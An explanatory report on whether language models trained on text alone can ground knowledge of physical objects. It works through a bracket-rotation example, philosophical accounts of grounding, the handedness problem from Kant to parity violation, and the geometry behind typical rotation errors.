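# Can a Language Model Know Physical Objects from Text Alone? Grounding and Rotation Errors

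## What grounding means and what a rotation question asks

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, that learns by predicting text. Much of that text concerns physical objects, including assembly manuals, patents and parts catalogues. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a system trained this way learns anything about the objects themselves, or only about how people write about them. The dispute is about grounding, which is whatever connects a system's words or internal states to the things in the world that they are about.

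Questions about turning an object are a good way to test for that connection, because anyone can check the answer with a piece of card, and people with the object in front of them seldom need to write the answer down.

### A bracket and a quarter turn

A flat, L-shaped bracket lies on a table. Its long arm points north, and its short arm points east from the north end of the long arm. The bracket has one screw hole, countersunk on the top face, meaning that the hole widens there into a shallow cone so the screw head can sit flush. Someone rotates the bracket a quarter turn clockwise, seen from above. Where do the arms point now?

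The long arm points east and the short arm points south, because a quarter turn clockwise moves every direction one step round the compass (north to east, east to south, south to west, west to north). The countersink still faces up because the bracket never left the table.

After the turn, the long arm points east and the short arm points south. It is easy to answer that the short arm points north, by assuming that the two arms swap directions. South is also easy to miss because the description never mentions it. But a bracket with its long arm pointing east and its short arm pointing north is the mirror image of the original, and no amount of turning on the table top will produce it. A finger moving along the long arm towards the corner turns left into the short arm on the original bracket, but right on the mirror image.

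### Frames of reference

The question needs the words "seen from above". To someone lying under a glass table, the same turn runs counterclockwise.

Any statement about direction depends on a frame of reference, the set of directions a speaker uses to describe position and orientation. Psychologists call a frame allocentric if it belongs to the surroundings, as north and east do, and egocentric if it belongs to an observer, as "my left" and "in front of me" do. Someone who stands on the south side of the table and looks north sees the short arm of the bracket go off to the right. If that person walks round to the north side and looks back, the short arm goes off to the left, even though the bracket hasn't moved and the short arm still points east.

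Walking around an object can change an observer's view in the same way as turning the object. If the person on the south side walks a quarter of the way round to the east side and faces the bracket again, the long arm points to their right and the short arm points towards them, as they would have seen from the south side after the clockwise turn. The two cases are the same in egocentric terms but differ in allocentric terms, because the long arm points east after the bracket turns and still points north after the observer walks. Answering a rotation question therefore requires keeping track of what moved as well as by how much.

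The linguist Stephen Levinson drew a finer division, which *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026) applies to spatial commands for computers. Levinson's absolute frame uses fixed directions such as north, the relative frame uses a viewpoint, typically the speaker's, and the intrinsic frame uses the object's own axes. A bracket has no natural front, but we can stipulate that the long arm points forwards and the countersunk face is the top. The short arm then points right, however anyone turns the bracket. With the intrinsic frame, we can catch the wrong answer above without a compass.

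Levinson found that speakers routinely change frames while describing a single scene, usually without announcing it. Much of the text that models learn from must therefore use "left" without indicating whose left it is. According to *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026), training pairs of images and text also rarely mark the viewpoint, although the same description can be true in one frame and false in another. (That paper counts "to the man's left" as allocentric because the man is not the viewer, but usage varies.) Some of the confusion remains after training. In *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), models sometimes worked out the correct heading and then drew a conclusion that contradicted it.

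### How a model learns from text, and from images

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's tokenizer, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable in that context. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

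Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Linguists had this idea in the 1950s, when J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." So a model can place "countersunk" near "screw" and "flush" without ever encountering a screw. Directions are harder to learn this way, since "left" and "right" appear in almost identical contexts and a rotation question depends entirely on the difference. The method may still work. If the training text contains a worked rotation problem, training the model to predict "south" at the right point reinforces whatever internal computation leads to "south", and that computation might carry over to other brackets. Experiments have to establish whether it does.

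A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also learns to take images as input. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes how one recent model does this. A separate network, the vision encoder, divides a picture into small square patches and computes a grid of features from them. The system merges each three-by-three block of the grid, converts the result into vectors like those the language model uses for words, and inserts them into the sequence where the picture occurs. The model then processes picture and text together. DeepSeek first trained the encoder alone on about 47 billion image-text pairs, taken from the descriptions that web pages attach to their pictures. It then trained the full model on 45 trillion tokens, with seven times as much text-only data as multimodal data.

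A model "trained with images" has still learned mostly from text. It may also learn less about rotation from its images than one would expect, because a web photograph labelled "steel corner bracket" pairs the bracket's appearance with its name but not with the direction it points.

### Text-only training and text-only input

"Text-only" can describe a model's training or its input. A model with text-only training has learned from written text and never from images, sound or action. Text-only input means that the model gets only words in a test, whatever it was trained on. The bracket question as worded above is text-only input for any model.

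This difference determines what a test result can prove. If a model trained only on text answers a wide range of such questions correctly, text was enough to teach the skill. If a VLM answers them correctly, the skill may have come from text, images or both. If a VLM fails, its training on images did not fix the problem, but the failure shows little about what text alone could teach a better model. Giving text-only prompts to a leading commercial VLM therefore does not measure what can be learned from text alone.

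Several well-known model families learned from text alone, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. OpenAI released two more such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes their training data as a "mostly English, text-only dataset", and the model card, *gpt-oss*, gives its size as trillions of tokens. DeepSeek's main series was also trained only on text through V4; *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still lists multimodal abilities as work in progress. V4.1-Flash, which followed in September 2026, had images in its data from the start of language-model training.

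Most of the leading commercial models are trained on more than text. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* (July 2026) compares several of them. Google, Meta and OpenAI all reported images, audio and video, while the open laboratories reported only text. Anthropic's models belong with the commercial group, since *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises that the model can read detailed images, which requires some training on images.

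The line between open and commercial developers has already blurred. DeepSeek has crossed it, and so have the developers of Apertus, a model family with open weights, data and code. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes further training of the existing text models on a mixture of text, images and audio, about 4 trillion tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one, with the architecture unchanged. Readers therefore need to know a model's version as well as its family to tell which kind of training it has had.

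Text-only training is also not completely isolated from images. The web now contains a lot of text written by other models, including VLMs. DeepSeek filters out model-generated text that adds little information, but no developer is likely to catch all of it. A text-only model may therefore learn a few things indirectly from models trained on images, though it learns far more in this way from people who have seen pictures.

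### Three senses of grounding

The classic statement of the problem is *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a machine could have a meaning of their own, beyond the meaning that people read into them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner could go from one to the next without finding out what any of them mean. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar with the help of a first language and experience of the world. Learning Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary seemed to him impossible, and a machine is closer to that position. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit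 rules, and he hoped that neural networks might connect the symbols to the senses. LLMs are neural networks, but those trained only on text have no senses to connect to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that the same puzzle arises for LLMs, with vectors in place of symbols, but that some models can escape it.

This debate is difficult partly because people use "grounding" to mean different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses, some of which (such as links from a program to a database) have little to do with brackets. Three senses matter for questions about physical objects.

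One sense of grounding is reference, as when the word "bracket" is about brackets. A speaker can refer to something while knowing very little about it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, recall the philosopher Hilary Putnam's case of a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech but still uses "elm" correctly, because the community includes experts who can.

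Another kind of grounding links a word to perceptual experience, such as how a bracket looks or how its edge feels in the hand. This was Harnad's own solution to the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that it connects one internal state to another, a word to a remembered look, without explaining how either connects to the world.

The remaining sense is practical competence, the ability to do things with brackets and answer questions about them. Harnad's list of what people can do with objects describes it fairly well: tell them apart, manipulate them, identify them, describe them, and respond to descriptions of them. Reference and competence are partly connected. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) argues that a dictionary is useful only to a reader who already knows some words by other means, "almost certainly" through the ability to pick out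 with the senses what those words refer to.

Still, any of the three can occur without the others. A clerk who orders a bracket by its part number refers to it successfully but may not know its shape. A fitter who has handled thousands of them can still pick up its mirror image by mistake. A ten-line program that stores the coordinates of the bracket's corners will rotate it correctly every time, without any experience of physical brackets.

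In this report, "usable grounding" means enough of a connection to an object to answer and act correctly about it, even if the model has not met that object before. This definition leaves open whether a model experiences anything and whether it needs a body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that intelligence requires grounding but not physical presence. They concede that physical intuition may require a body, but respond that intelligence can do without physical intuition. That may be right about intelligence in general, but it doesn't help with an object like a bracket, where we mostly want to know about physical intuition.

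The condition about unfamiliar objects guards against answers recalled from memory. Training data are so large that a model can sometimes answer by reproducing something close to what it has read, and Millière and Buckner recommend treating this as the default explanation until evidence rules it out. One correct answer to the bracket question is weak evidence. Better evidence would be correct answers when the long arm starts out pointing south-west, when the turn is counterclockwise, when the object has a third arm that no catalogue lists, or when the model has to describe what a person on the far side of the table would see. The answers should also be consistent, so that four quarter turns bring the bracket back to where it began. Acting correctly also requires giving instructions that a person or a robot could follow to put the screw in from the countersunk side.

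The model's method does not matter under this definition. If it writes out the compass rule for each arm and is right every time, it has usable grounding for flat turns on a table. It might still make mistakes about the same bracket once somebody picks it up.

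## What philosophers say text can and cannot supply

A model that always applies the compass rule correctly can turn a bracket on a table without error. Most philosophers who write about grounding ask instead whether anything inside such a model is about brackets. They disagree about what text lacks because they disagree about what meaning is. Only some of their arguments imply anything about the mistakes a model will make.

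### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument against learning meaning from text alone in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It manages small talk, but Bender and Koller expect it to fail when the castaway asks for help with a new invention, a coconut catapult, because it has never come across a coconut and cannot tell what the word refers to.

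The argument behind the story runs as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker intends to communicate, and speakers mostly intend to communicate about things outside language.
2. Text contains only the form of expressions, that is, the marks and their order.
3. A learner with no other access to speakers' intentions cannot recover them from form.
4. So a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning.

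Suppose the castaways had talked about compass directions for years before one of them telegraphed the bracket question. The octopus could well reply "south", because the rule that takes east to south is a pattern in the messages. It would have a harder time helping someone make a bracket out of driftwood. The plan would have to work on the island, and the castaways may never have mentioned that driftwood splits if someone drills a hole too near the end.

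Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they expect a superintelligent octopus to do better. In their version of the story, the castaways may never notice the switch. The octopus would have an answer, though a plausible plan may not work when the castaway tries it.

They also hold that text contains more than form. Word order often matches the order of events, and words for closely related things tend to appear near each other. "Insert the screw, fit the washer, tighten the nut" lists the steps in the order a fitter does them, so the arrangement of the words reflects some of the structure of the job.

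Bender and Koller predict that the language of a system without access to intentions will "eventually diverge" from that of a speaker who has such access, but they don't say when or on what sort of question. A correct answer about a bracket therefore never counts against their claim, and a wrong one supports it no more than a wrong answer about a recipe would.

In work summarised by Xie and Alanwar, William Merrill and colleagues later gave the argument a mathematical form. They showed that a learner can emulate meaning from the assertions in a text if the language is strongly transparent, which requires an expression to have the same value wherever it occurs. If the value can change with context, emulation can be uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to achieve it. "East" is nearly transparent, while the value of "left" depends on who is looking. Models may handle compass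 directions better than left and right, but the theorem supports this only weakly. It shows that for some context-dependent languages no learner can emulate meaning, but not whether the English use of "left" is that difficult.

### Getting round the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, also conclude that text is not enough, but they identify a different gap. They argue that people connect words to things by perceiving them, by handling them, and by belonging to a community whose members can ask each other to justify what they say. Text written by such people already has meaning. A model that learns from it picks up regularities in how people describe the world, without any contact of its own with that world. LLMs therefore get round the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded, but this does not give them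 grounding of their own.

They also give a formal test of when a model's answer is reliable. Take a question, and let R be the set of conclusions that a well-informed person could draw by consulting good texts about it. Let M be the set of conclusions that a reader would draw from the model's answer. The answer is sound when

M ⊆ R,

which means that everything in the answer is also something the well-informed person could have concluded. For the bracket, R includes "the long arm points east", "the short arm points south" and "the countersink faces up". An answer that mentions only the long arm is incomplete but sound. A refusal is sound too, since the empty set is a subset of every set. An answer that has the short arm pointing north is unsound.

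The same test applies when someone leaves out "seen from above". The prompt then fits two questions, and a safe answer may include only what is true for both. The arms end up pointing east and south if the turn is clockwise from above, but west and north if it is clockwise from below. The countersink faces up in both cases, but the direction of each arm differs, so a model is right to ask which view the speaker means.

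The diagram behind this test also has an arrow for experience, running directly from the person to the world. The model has no such arrow, and the claim that LLMs lack grounding rests on its absence. But Floridi and colleagues state that they do not use the experience arrow in their analysis of errors, because their standard for a correct answer also depends on texts. They trace errors to six other causes: the splitting of text into tokens, the choice of training data, faulty generalisation, ambiguous prompts, randomness in the output, and misreading by the user. None of these is specific to spatial questions, and all of them could also affect a model with a camera.

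They believe that errors of some kind are built into this type of system, so they expect soundness to be widespread but never total. They make no forecast about rotation. On their view, a model that never made a mistake about a bracket would have got around the grounding problem very successfully without solving it.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), deny that meaning has to come from contact with things. They rely on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. If the theory is right and training on text gives a model internal states that stand in many of the same relations, the model has captured an important part of what the words mean.

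Someone who has the concept "countersunk", for example, will infer that the screw goes in from the widened side of the hole, that a flat-headed screw will sit flush and a round-headed one won't, and that turning the bracket over puts the wide end of the hole underneath. On this theory, understanding the word is mostly being disposed to make these inferences. The theory also works well for things that don't exist. Engineers can understand a patent's description of a bracket that nobody has ever manufactured, even though the description refers to nothing.

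Directions suit the theory particularly well. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in their 2023 preprint that people define left relative to right and east relative to west, and a quarter turn is just a relation among the four compass words. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that a model might acquire such relations because people's practice of referring to things leaves relational traces in language, which training can convert into stable numerical relations inside the model.

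Floridi and colleagues reply that a human concept has its role partly because of what people see, touch and do. The disagreement is over what belongs in the role. If the role of "countersunk" includes running a finger over the hole and feeling that the screw head sticks out, a text-trained model has at most part of the role. If the role consists only of inferences that people can put into words, the model may have nearly all of it. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models capture important aspects of meaning, so their claim is compatible with a role that includes touch.

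This position ties meaning more closely to getting things right than the others here do. If having the concept of a clockwise turn consists largely in drawing the right inferences, a model that regularly says a clockwise turn takes east to north has a defective concept, or a different one. But we cannot predict from the theory whether a given model will make that mistake, because that depends on the relations it learned in training. Even if one model lacks the right relations, another might still acquire them from text.

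### Carrying information, and being kept for it

Coelho Mollo and Millière, who published the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* in February 2026, take on the harder task of showing that a text-trained model's states can refer. They borrow two conditions from philosophical theories of how brains represent things:

1. The internal state carries information about the thing in the world, possibly through a long chain of intermediaries.
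2. Evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carries that information, and so gave it the function of doing so.

The second condition makes error possible. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping explains why hearts still exist, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. In the same way, a state that has the function of tracking something can misrepresent it.

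Text-trained models meet the first condition through people. Fitters handle brackets and write manuals, and models learn from the manuals. This link is indirect, but so are the links behind most human knowledge. People can talk about enriched uranium, for example, though hardly any of them have been near it.

The second condition is harder to meet, because initial training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Developers commonly reward answers that people judge to be accurate, and whether an answer is accurate depends on how things are. If raters prefer "south" to "north" in the bracket question, and training on their preferences strengthens a state that tracks where the short arm points, that state then has the function of tracking the arm.

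They also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in some domains. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. "The short arm points south", "the shorter leg runs southwards" and "the long arm's end turns down towards the south" could all describe the same bracket. A model can predict such sentences more efficiently by representing how the arms are arranged than by memorising each wording.

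Coelho Mollo and Millière's best evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal activity encoded each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. When they edited this activity to switch a square from the opponent's to the current player's, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a game has a fixed set of pieces and strict rules, while ordinary text is much messier, so they expect models to develop such encodings only in limited domains. Rotating flat objects by quarter turns could be one, since it also has few, strict rules.

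Floridi and colleagues object that any such tracking is parasitic on the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that dependence on people explains how a state came to refer but leaves open whether it does. Both sides describe the same chain from bracket to fitter to manual to model. They disagree about whether the model's link to the bracket through that chain counts as its own, and wrong answers about brackets would not settle that disagreement, however many there were.

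Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a thought experiment called Swamp LLM, in which a new model's random parameters happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. They hold that the new model's states refer to nothing, because they have no history. But the two models have the same parameters, so if both run in the same way, they will give the same answers to every bracket question, including the same wrong ones. On this account, nobody could tell from the answers alone which model was grounded.

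Poor accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because a model that often gets things wrong can still have states whose function is to track the world. The wrong answer "north" misrepresents the bracket, which is possible only if the model's states are about brackets.

### Why images and a body might not matter

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude from their two conditions that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A text-trained model can satisfy both conditions without them, and a camera or robot arm does not by itself give any internal state the function of tracking the world.

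The preprint illustrates the second half of the claim with CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. Its training rewards correct matches but sets no standard for being right about the object in the picture. The preprint's other example is SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The developers did not train the language model on whether the steps succeeded, so a similar robot could keep dropping brackets without the model changing.

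In a more recent post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the interesting cases have changed. Developers now train some robot models, including Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, on images, language, body position and actions together. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot bring about the intended result. In these models, a body does contribute to reference, through what training rewards.

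Images could still help a model learn about brackets. The preprint describes a hypothetical model that learns from recordings of everything a person's senses and muscles register. Such recordings would not guarantee reference, but they would contain far more information about the world's structure than text does. Coelho Mollo and Millière place text, captioned images and full recordings on a scale of increasing information. They also mention that images may give more direct access to shape, since a picture of an L-shaped bracket has that shape and the word "bracket" does not. Their account of reference is therefore compatible with image training halving a model's rotation errors or having no effect on them.

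In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers addresses thought, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière address reference. Chalmers argues that there could in principle be a pure thinker, a being that thinks without any senses. If so, an LLM's lack of senses does not prove that it cannot think. The argument does not show that any existing model thinks. It also has no consequences for bracket questions, because a being that can think may still be bad at rotation.

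### Relations without perceptual content

Xie and Alanwar take an intermediate position that is more useful for explaining errors. They compare language to a codebook, a table that sender and receiver both hold. Each word is an index to an entry in the table. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, so a model can learn from it which entries are alike and how they combine. The content of an entry comes from the receiver's own senses, so a model without sensors has to infer it from neighbouring entries.

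They illustrate the loss with a parlour game in which one person describes a picture and another, who can't see it, draws it from the description. The drawing is usually close enough for a third person to guess what the picture showed, but it is never the same. Someone who drew our bracket from the description at the start would get an L with one hole in it, but would have to invent the width of the arms, the curve of the corner and the position of the hole.

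Colour words are the clearest case of content that text leaves out. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking students what "red" means. They always struggle to answer, although they can all recognise red things, because people learn the word by seeing things that others call red. By contrast, anyone who knows the compass can learn the rule for a clockwise quarter turn from a single sentence.

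If Xie and Alanwar are right, text should teach models to rotate a described object fairly well, because the task is mostly about relations. Models should do worse on the colour of zinc plating or the feel of the rough edge that a drill leaves. Similarly, people born blind agree with sighted people on most points about how animals look, but differ on colour.

Shape is harder to classify. A sentence can state the lengths of a bracket's arms and the angle between them, which are relations, but what people see when they glance at the bracket is content. Handedness is the hardest case, because a bracket and its mirror image have the same lengths and the same angle. It isn't obvious whether the difference between them counts as relation or content in the codebook's terms.

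### Why spatial errors leave most of these positions standing

Errors can test a position only if it implies something about them. For Floridi and colleagues, grounding is contact with the world through one's own perception, action and social life. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, it is an indirect link to the world plus the right training history. Correct answers are not part of either definition. Someone with a lifetime of contact can still make mistakes, like the fitter who picks up the mirror-image bracket, and a model without the right history could answer everything correctly.

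Predicting that an ungrounded model will wrongly answer "north" requires a further premise, that the correct answer depends on whatever the model lacks. This premise looks false for the bracket on the table, because the compass rule is enough to get the answer and people can write that rule down. The premise is more believable for a task such as feeling whether a screw has started to cross its thread. If a model failed at that task, the failure would support the premise for that task, but it would not show which account of grounding is correct.

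The division between relations and content is easier to test because it implies that text-trained models should do better on questions about directions than on questions about colours and textures. Finding that they do at least as well on colours and textures would count against the division. But one model's mistakes about a bracket would be weak evidence against it, because the model may have read too few worked examples of rotation, in which case more text could correct the mistakes.

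## What a description settles about orientation, and which errors to expect

Even a complete list of lengths and angles cannot distinguish a bracket from its mirror image. Words such as "east" and "clockwise" can make that distinction if the reader knows which way east is. So some rotation errors could come from learning only from text, but others need a different explanation.

### Measurements without directions

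Place the bracket on a grid in which x runs east, y runs north and z runs up. Three arrows describe it:

- a = (0, 2, 0) runs north along the long arm to the corner.
- b = (1, 0, 0) runs east from the corner along the short arm.
- c = (0, 0, 1) points up through the hole, from the plain face to the countersunk face.

A finger that follows a and then b turns right at the corner, because it arrives heading north and leaves heading east.

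Suppose someone measures the bracket but records no directions. The arrows have lengths 2, 1 and 1. The distance from the south end of the long arm to the tip of the short arm is √5, so by Pythagoras' theorem the arms meet at a right angle. All such measurements fit into a three-by-three table of dot products, where the dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The diagonal entries here are 4, 1 and 1, and the rest are zero because different arrows meet at right angles. With zeros off the diagonal, the table's determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, 4 × 1 × 1 = 4.

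That determinant equals the square of the volume of the box that has the three arrows as edges. Our box measures 2 by 1 by 1, so its volume is 2. The formula a · (b × c) gives the volume a sign that depends on which way round the arrows go. The cross product b × c is an arrow at right angles to both b and c. For the bracket, b × c = (0, −1, 0), and the signed volume is −2. On the mirror image the short arm points west, so b = (−1, 0, 0), b × c = (0, 1, 0), and the signed volume is +2. Both signed volumes square to 4, so the measurements fit either object.

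More measurements would not help, because a reflection leaves the distance between any two points unchanged. Similarly, Huggett (2024) argues in *Through the Looking Glass and What Immanuel Found There* that someone building a hand from a complete list of the relations between its parts could end up with a left or a right one.

Measuring x towards the west would swap the two values, so the minus sign means nothing by itself. The values distinguish the bracket from its mirror image because they differ and no rotation changes them. Turning the bracket over about its long arm makes the short arm point west, as on the mirror image, but the countersink now faces down. The arrows become (0, 2, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1), and the signed volume is still −2.

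In ordinary space, an object is handed, meaning that it differs from its mirror image, only if no plane divides it into mirrored halves. Huggett's example is the letter F, which is handed on the page but not in a room, where anyone can turn it over. The same is true of a plain L cut from card. Our bracket is handed because the countersink makes its two faces different. If both arms had the same length and the hole sat at the corner, the bracket would have a diagonal plane of symmetry through the corner, and a factory would need to make only one version.

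### Kant's hand and a telephone call to Mars

In 1768 Immanuel Kant wrote that a left hand and a right hand can match in shape and size, yet "the surface which encloses the one cannot possibly enclose the other". Philosophers call such pairs incongruent counterparts. Kant thought that if the first thing ever created were a single human hand, it would have to be either left or right, even with nothing to compare it with, so its handedness must lie in its relation to space itself. In 1770 he added that words could not convey the difference between counterparts. According to *Handedness, Idealism, and Freedom* (2021), he also used handed objects to argue that space is only a form of human perception.

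Huggett thinks that a hand alone in the universe is neither left nor right. On this view, handedness depends on how things fit together. Hands of the same shape and size fall into two groups, and any hand could take the place of another in its group. Which group we call "left" is a convention, so a learner needs a sample to find out which one it is, and can usually use their own hands.

In a 1964 book, the science writer Martin Gardner recast the puzzle as a problem about communication. Suppose we exchange messages with beings on a distant planet, and there is no object that we and they can both see. How could we tell them which side we mean by "left"? Gardner called this the Ozma problem, after Project Ozma, an early search for such messages.

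Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge, Part II* retells a version of it that the physicist Richard Feynman gave in a lecture the same year. A Martian on the telephone wants to know what people look like. We can give our height as a multiple of the size of a hydrogen atom, but when we say that the heart is on the left, the Martian asks which side that is. We might suggest dissolving beet sugar in water, because the solution rotates polarised light in one direction, but Mars has no beets. Sugar from living things there might instead have the mirror-image form, since the form that life uses on Earth may be an accident of evolution.

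Physics could not help either while physicists believed that a process and its mirror image must behave alike, a principle called conservation of parity. Late in 1956, Chien-Shiung Wu of Columbia University and a team at the US National Bureau of Standards tested the principle on cobalt-60, a radioactive metal whose nuclei emit electrons. NIST's *Reversal of the Parity Conservation Law in Nuclear Physics* describes how the team cooled a crystal containing the cobalt to about 0.003 degrees above absolute zero, so that heat barely disturbed the nuclei, and lined up their spins with a magnetic field. They counted the electrons, reversed the field and counted again. More electrons came out opposite to the spin direction, which by convention is the way a right thumb points when the fingers curl with the rotation.

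Forman (1982) explains in *Parity* that in a mirror beside the cobalt, the spin would be reversed, but most electrons would still leave on the same side. Most electrons in the mirror would therefore leave along the spin, which does not happen in real cobalt. Wu, Ambler and colleagues (1957) published the result for real cobalt that February.

We can now tell the Martian to wind a coil of wire around very cold cobalt-60, pass a current through the coil, and imagine standing inside it with their feet towards the side where more of the cobalt's electrons come out. The electrons in the wire in front of the Martian will be flowing to the Martian's right.

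The Martian still has to do the experiment, because our words describe only the procedure, and the handedness comes from the cobalt. Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge Part III* gives an easier method. We could send a radio wave whose electric field turns like a corkscrew as it travels, and the Martian could measure which way it turns. This works because the wave is itself a handed object that we have sent to Mars.

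### What text ties together and what it leaves loose

A language model trained only on text has no cobalt to experiment with and no hands to compare, but it has far more to go on than the Martian, because human writing connects left and right to many other things. Clock hands move from 12 to 3, east is on the right of a map with north at the top, English runs from left to right, and most screws go in when turned clockwise. Each of these facts links one handed thing to another, much as Huggett links hands to screws by noting that a right-handed screw advances the way the right thumb points when the screw turns the way the fingers curl. A model that learns enough of these links can get from any one of these things to the others.

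All the links could be correct without fixing which side is left. On a mirror image of the whole Earth, people could use words for their surroundings just as we do for ours. Their hearts would be on the side they call left, and their clocks would turn in the direction they call clockwise. Their books would match ours word for word, except for some on nuclear and particle physics, where their results for cobalt would contradict ours. A model trained on their text would be practically identical to one trained on ours. Huggett similarly remarks that if our mirror duplicates ever invaded, we could identify them by asking them to raise their left hands.

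The text-trained model lacks anchoring, which means tying a description's directions to one actual object, camera or machine. Anchoring takes little information. To place a bracket of known shape, someone needs three angles to say how it is turned and one yes-or-no fact to say which of its two mirror forms it has. An experiment reported by Coelho Mollo and Millière suggests that a model may also need little. Researchers showed language models how a few direction words matched positions on a grid. The largest model, GPT-3, extended the pattern to words and grids it had not seen, even when the researchers had rotated the grid, but the smaller models could not. GPT-3 received the grids as text, so the experiment tested attaching words to a new layout rather than to a camera, but the result suggests that GPT-3 had already learned how the words relate to one another.

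When a question and its answer are both in words, the model's inner picture doesn't need to be anchored to real directions. Suppose the picture is flipped, so that the side labelled "east" is where we would draw west. We tell the model that the long arm points north and ask where it will point after a quarter turn clockwise. Clockwise goes from north to east, so the arm in the picture swings towards the side labelled "east", and the model outputs "east". We take that word to mean the real east, which is correct, because the flip between our words and the picture is undone when the picture is turned back into words.

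*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a more specific internal representation, in which "left", "above" and "in front" correspond to three perpendicular directions and "above and left" is the sum of two of them. Three perpendicular directions can be arranged in two mirror-image ways, and the sums work equally well in both.

So if a model gets the bracket question wrong when it is asked in words with the viewpoint stated, missing anchoring is not the reason. Nor does missing anchoring explain a result in *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (2025), where models handled up-and-down moves in grid puzzles better than left-and-right ones. The puzzles and their answers were both grids, and the direction words did not refer to anything outside them, so the difference does not arise because "left"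 needs a handed sample and "up" does not.

### Working out a turn

On the table top, a quarter turn clockwise, seen from above, takes the point (x, y) to (y, −x). The long arm (0, 2) becomes (2, 0), which is east, and the short arm (1, 0) becomes (0, −1), which is south. The same rule covers other starting positions. An arm pointing south-west, along (−1, −1), ends up along (−1, 1), which is north-west. Four turns in a row give (y, −x), (−x, −y), (−y, x) and finally (x, y), where the arm started. For a clockwise turn through any angle θ, the rule is

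(x, y) → (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ).

The tempting wrong answer, with the long arm east and the short arm north, comes from dropping the minus sign and using (y, x). Swapping the coordinates this way reflects the bracket across a line running from south-west to north-east. This changes the signed volume from −2 to +2, whereas a rotation would leave it unchanged.

Another wrong answer has the long arm pointing west and the short arm pointing north. It comes from the rule (−y, x), a quarter turn counterclockwise. The signed volume stays at −2, so the answer describes the correct bracket turned in the wrong direction. A grader can use the sign to tell a reflection from a wrong turn, and the two errors suggest different causes.

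In three dimensions, the order of turns also matters. One example is a tilt of +90° about the x axis, which raises the north side of the bracket, combined with a turn of +90° about the z axis, which is counterclockwise seen from above.

| | Long arm | Short arm | Countersink faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | north | east | up |
| Tilt, then turn | up | north | east |
| Turn, then tilt | west | up | south |

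The final direction of the arrow c, which starts out pointing up, depends on the order of the rotations. Tilting first points the countersink south, and the turn then moves it east, so c ends along +x. Turning first leaves c pointing up, and the tilt then points it south, along −y.

"Rotate 90° about x, then 90° about z" is still ambiguous, because the axes might belong to the table or to the bracket. If they belong to the bracket, the first rotation turns the z axis along with the countersink until both point south. The second rotation then spins the bracket around that axis, so the countersink still faces south, as in the bottom row. Someone can therefore apply both rotations correctly and still get the wrong orientation by assuming the wrong set of axes.

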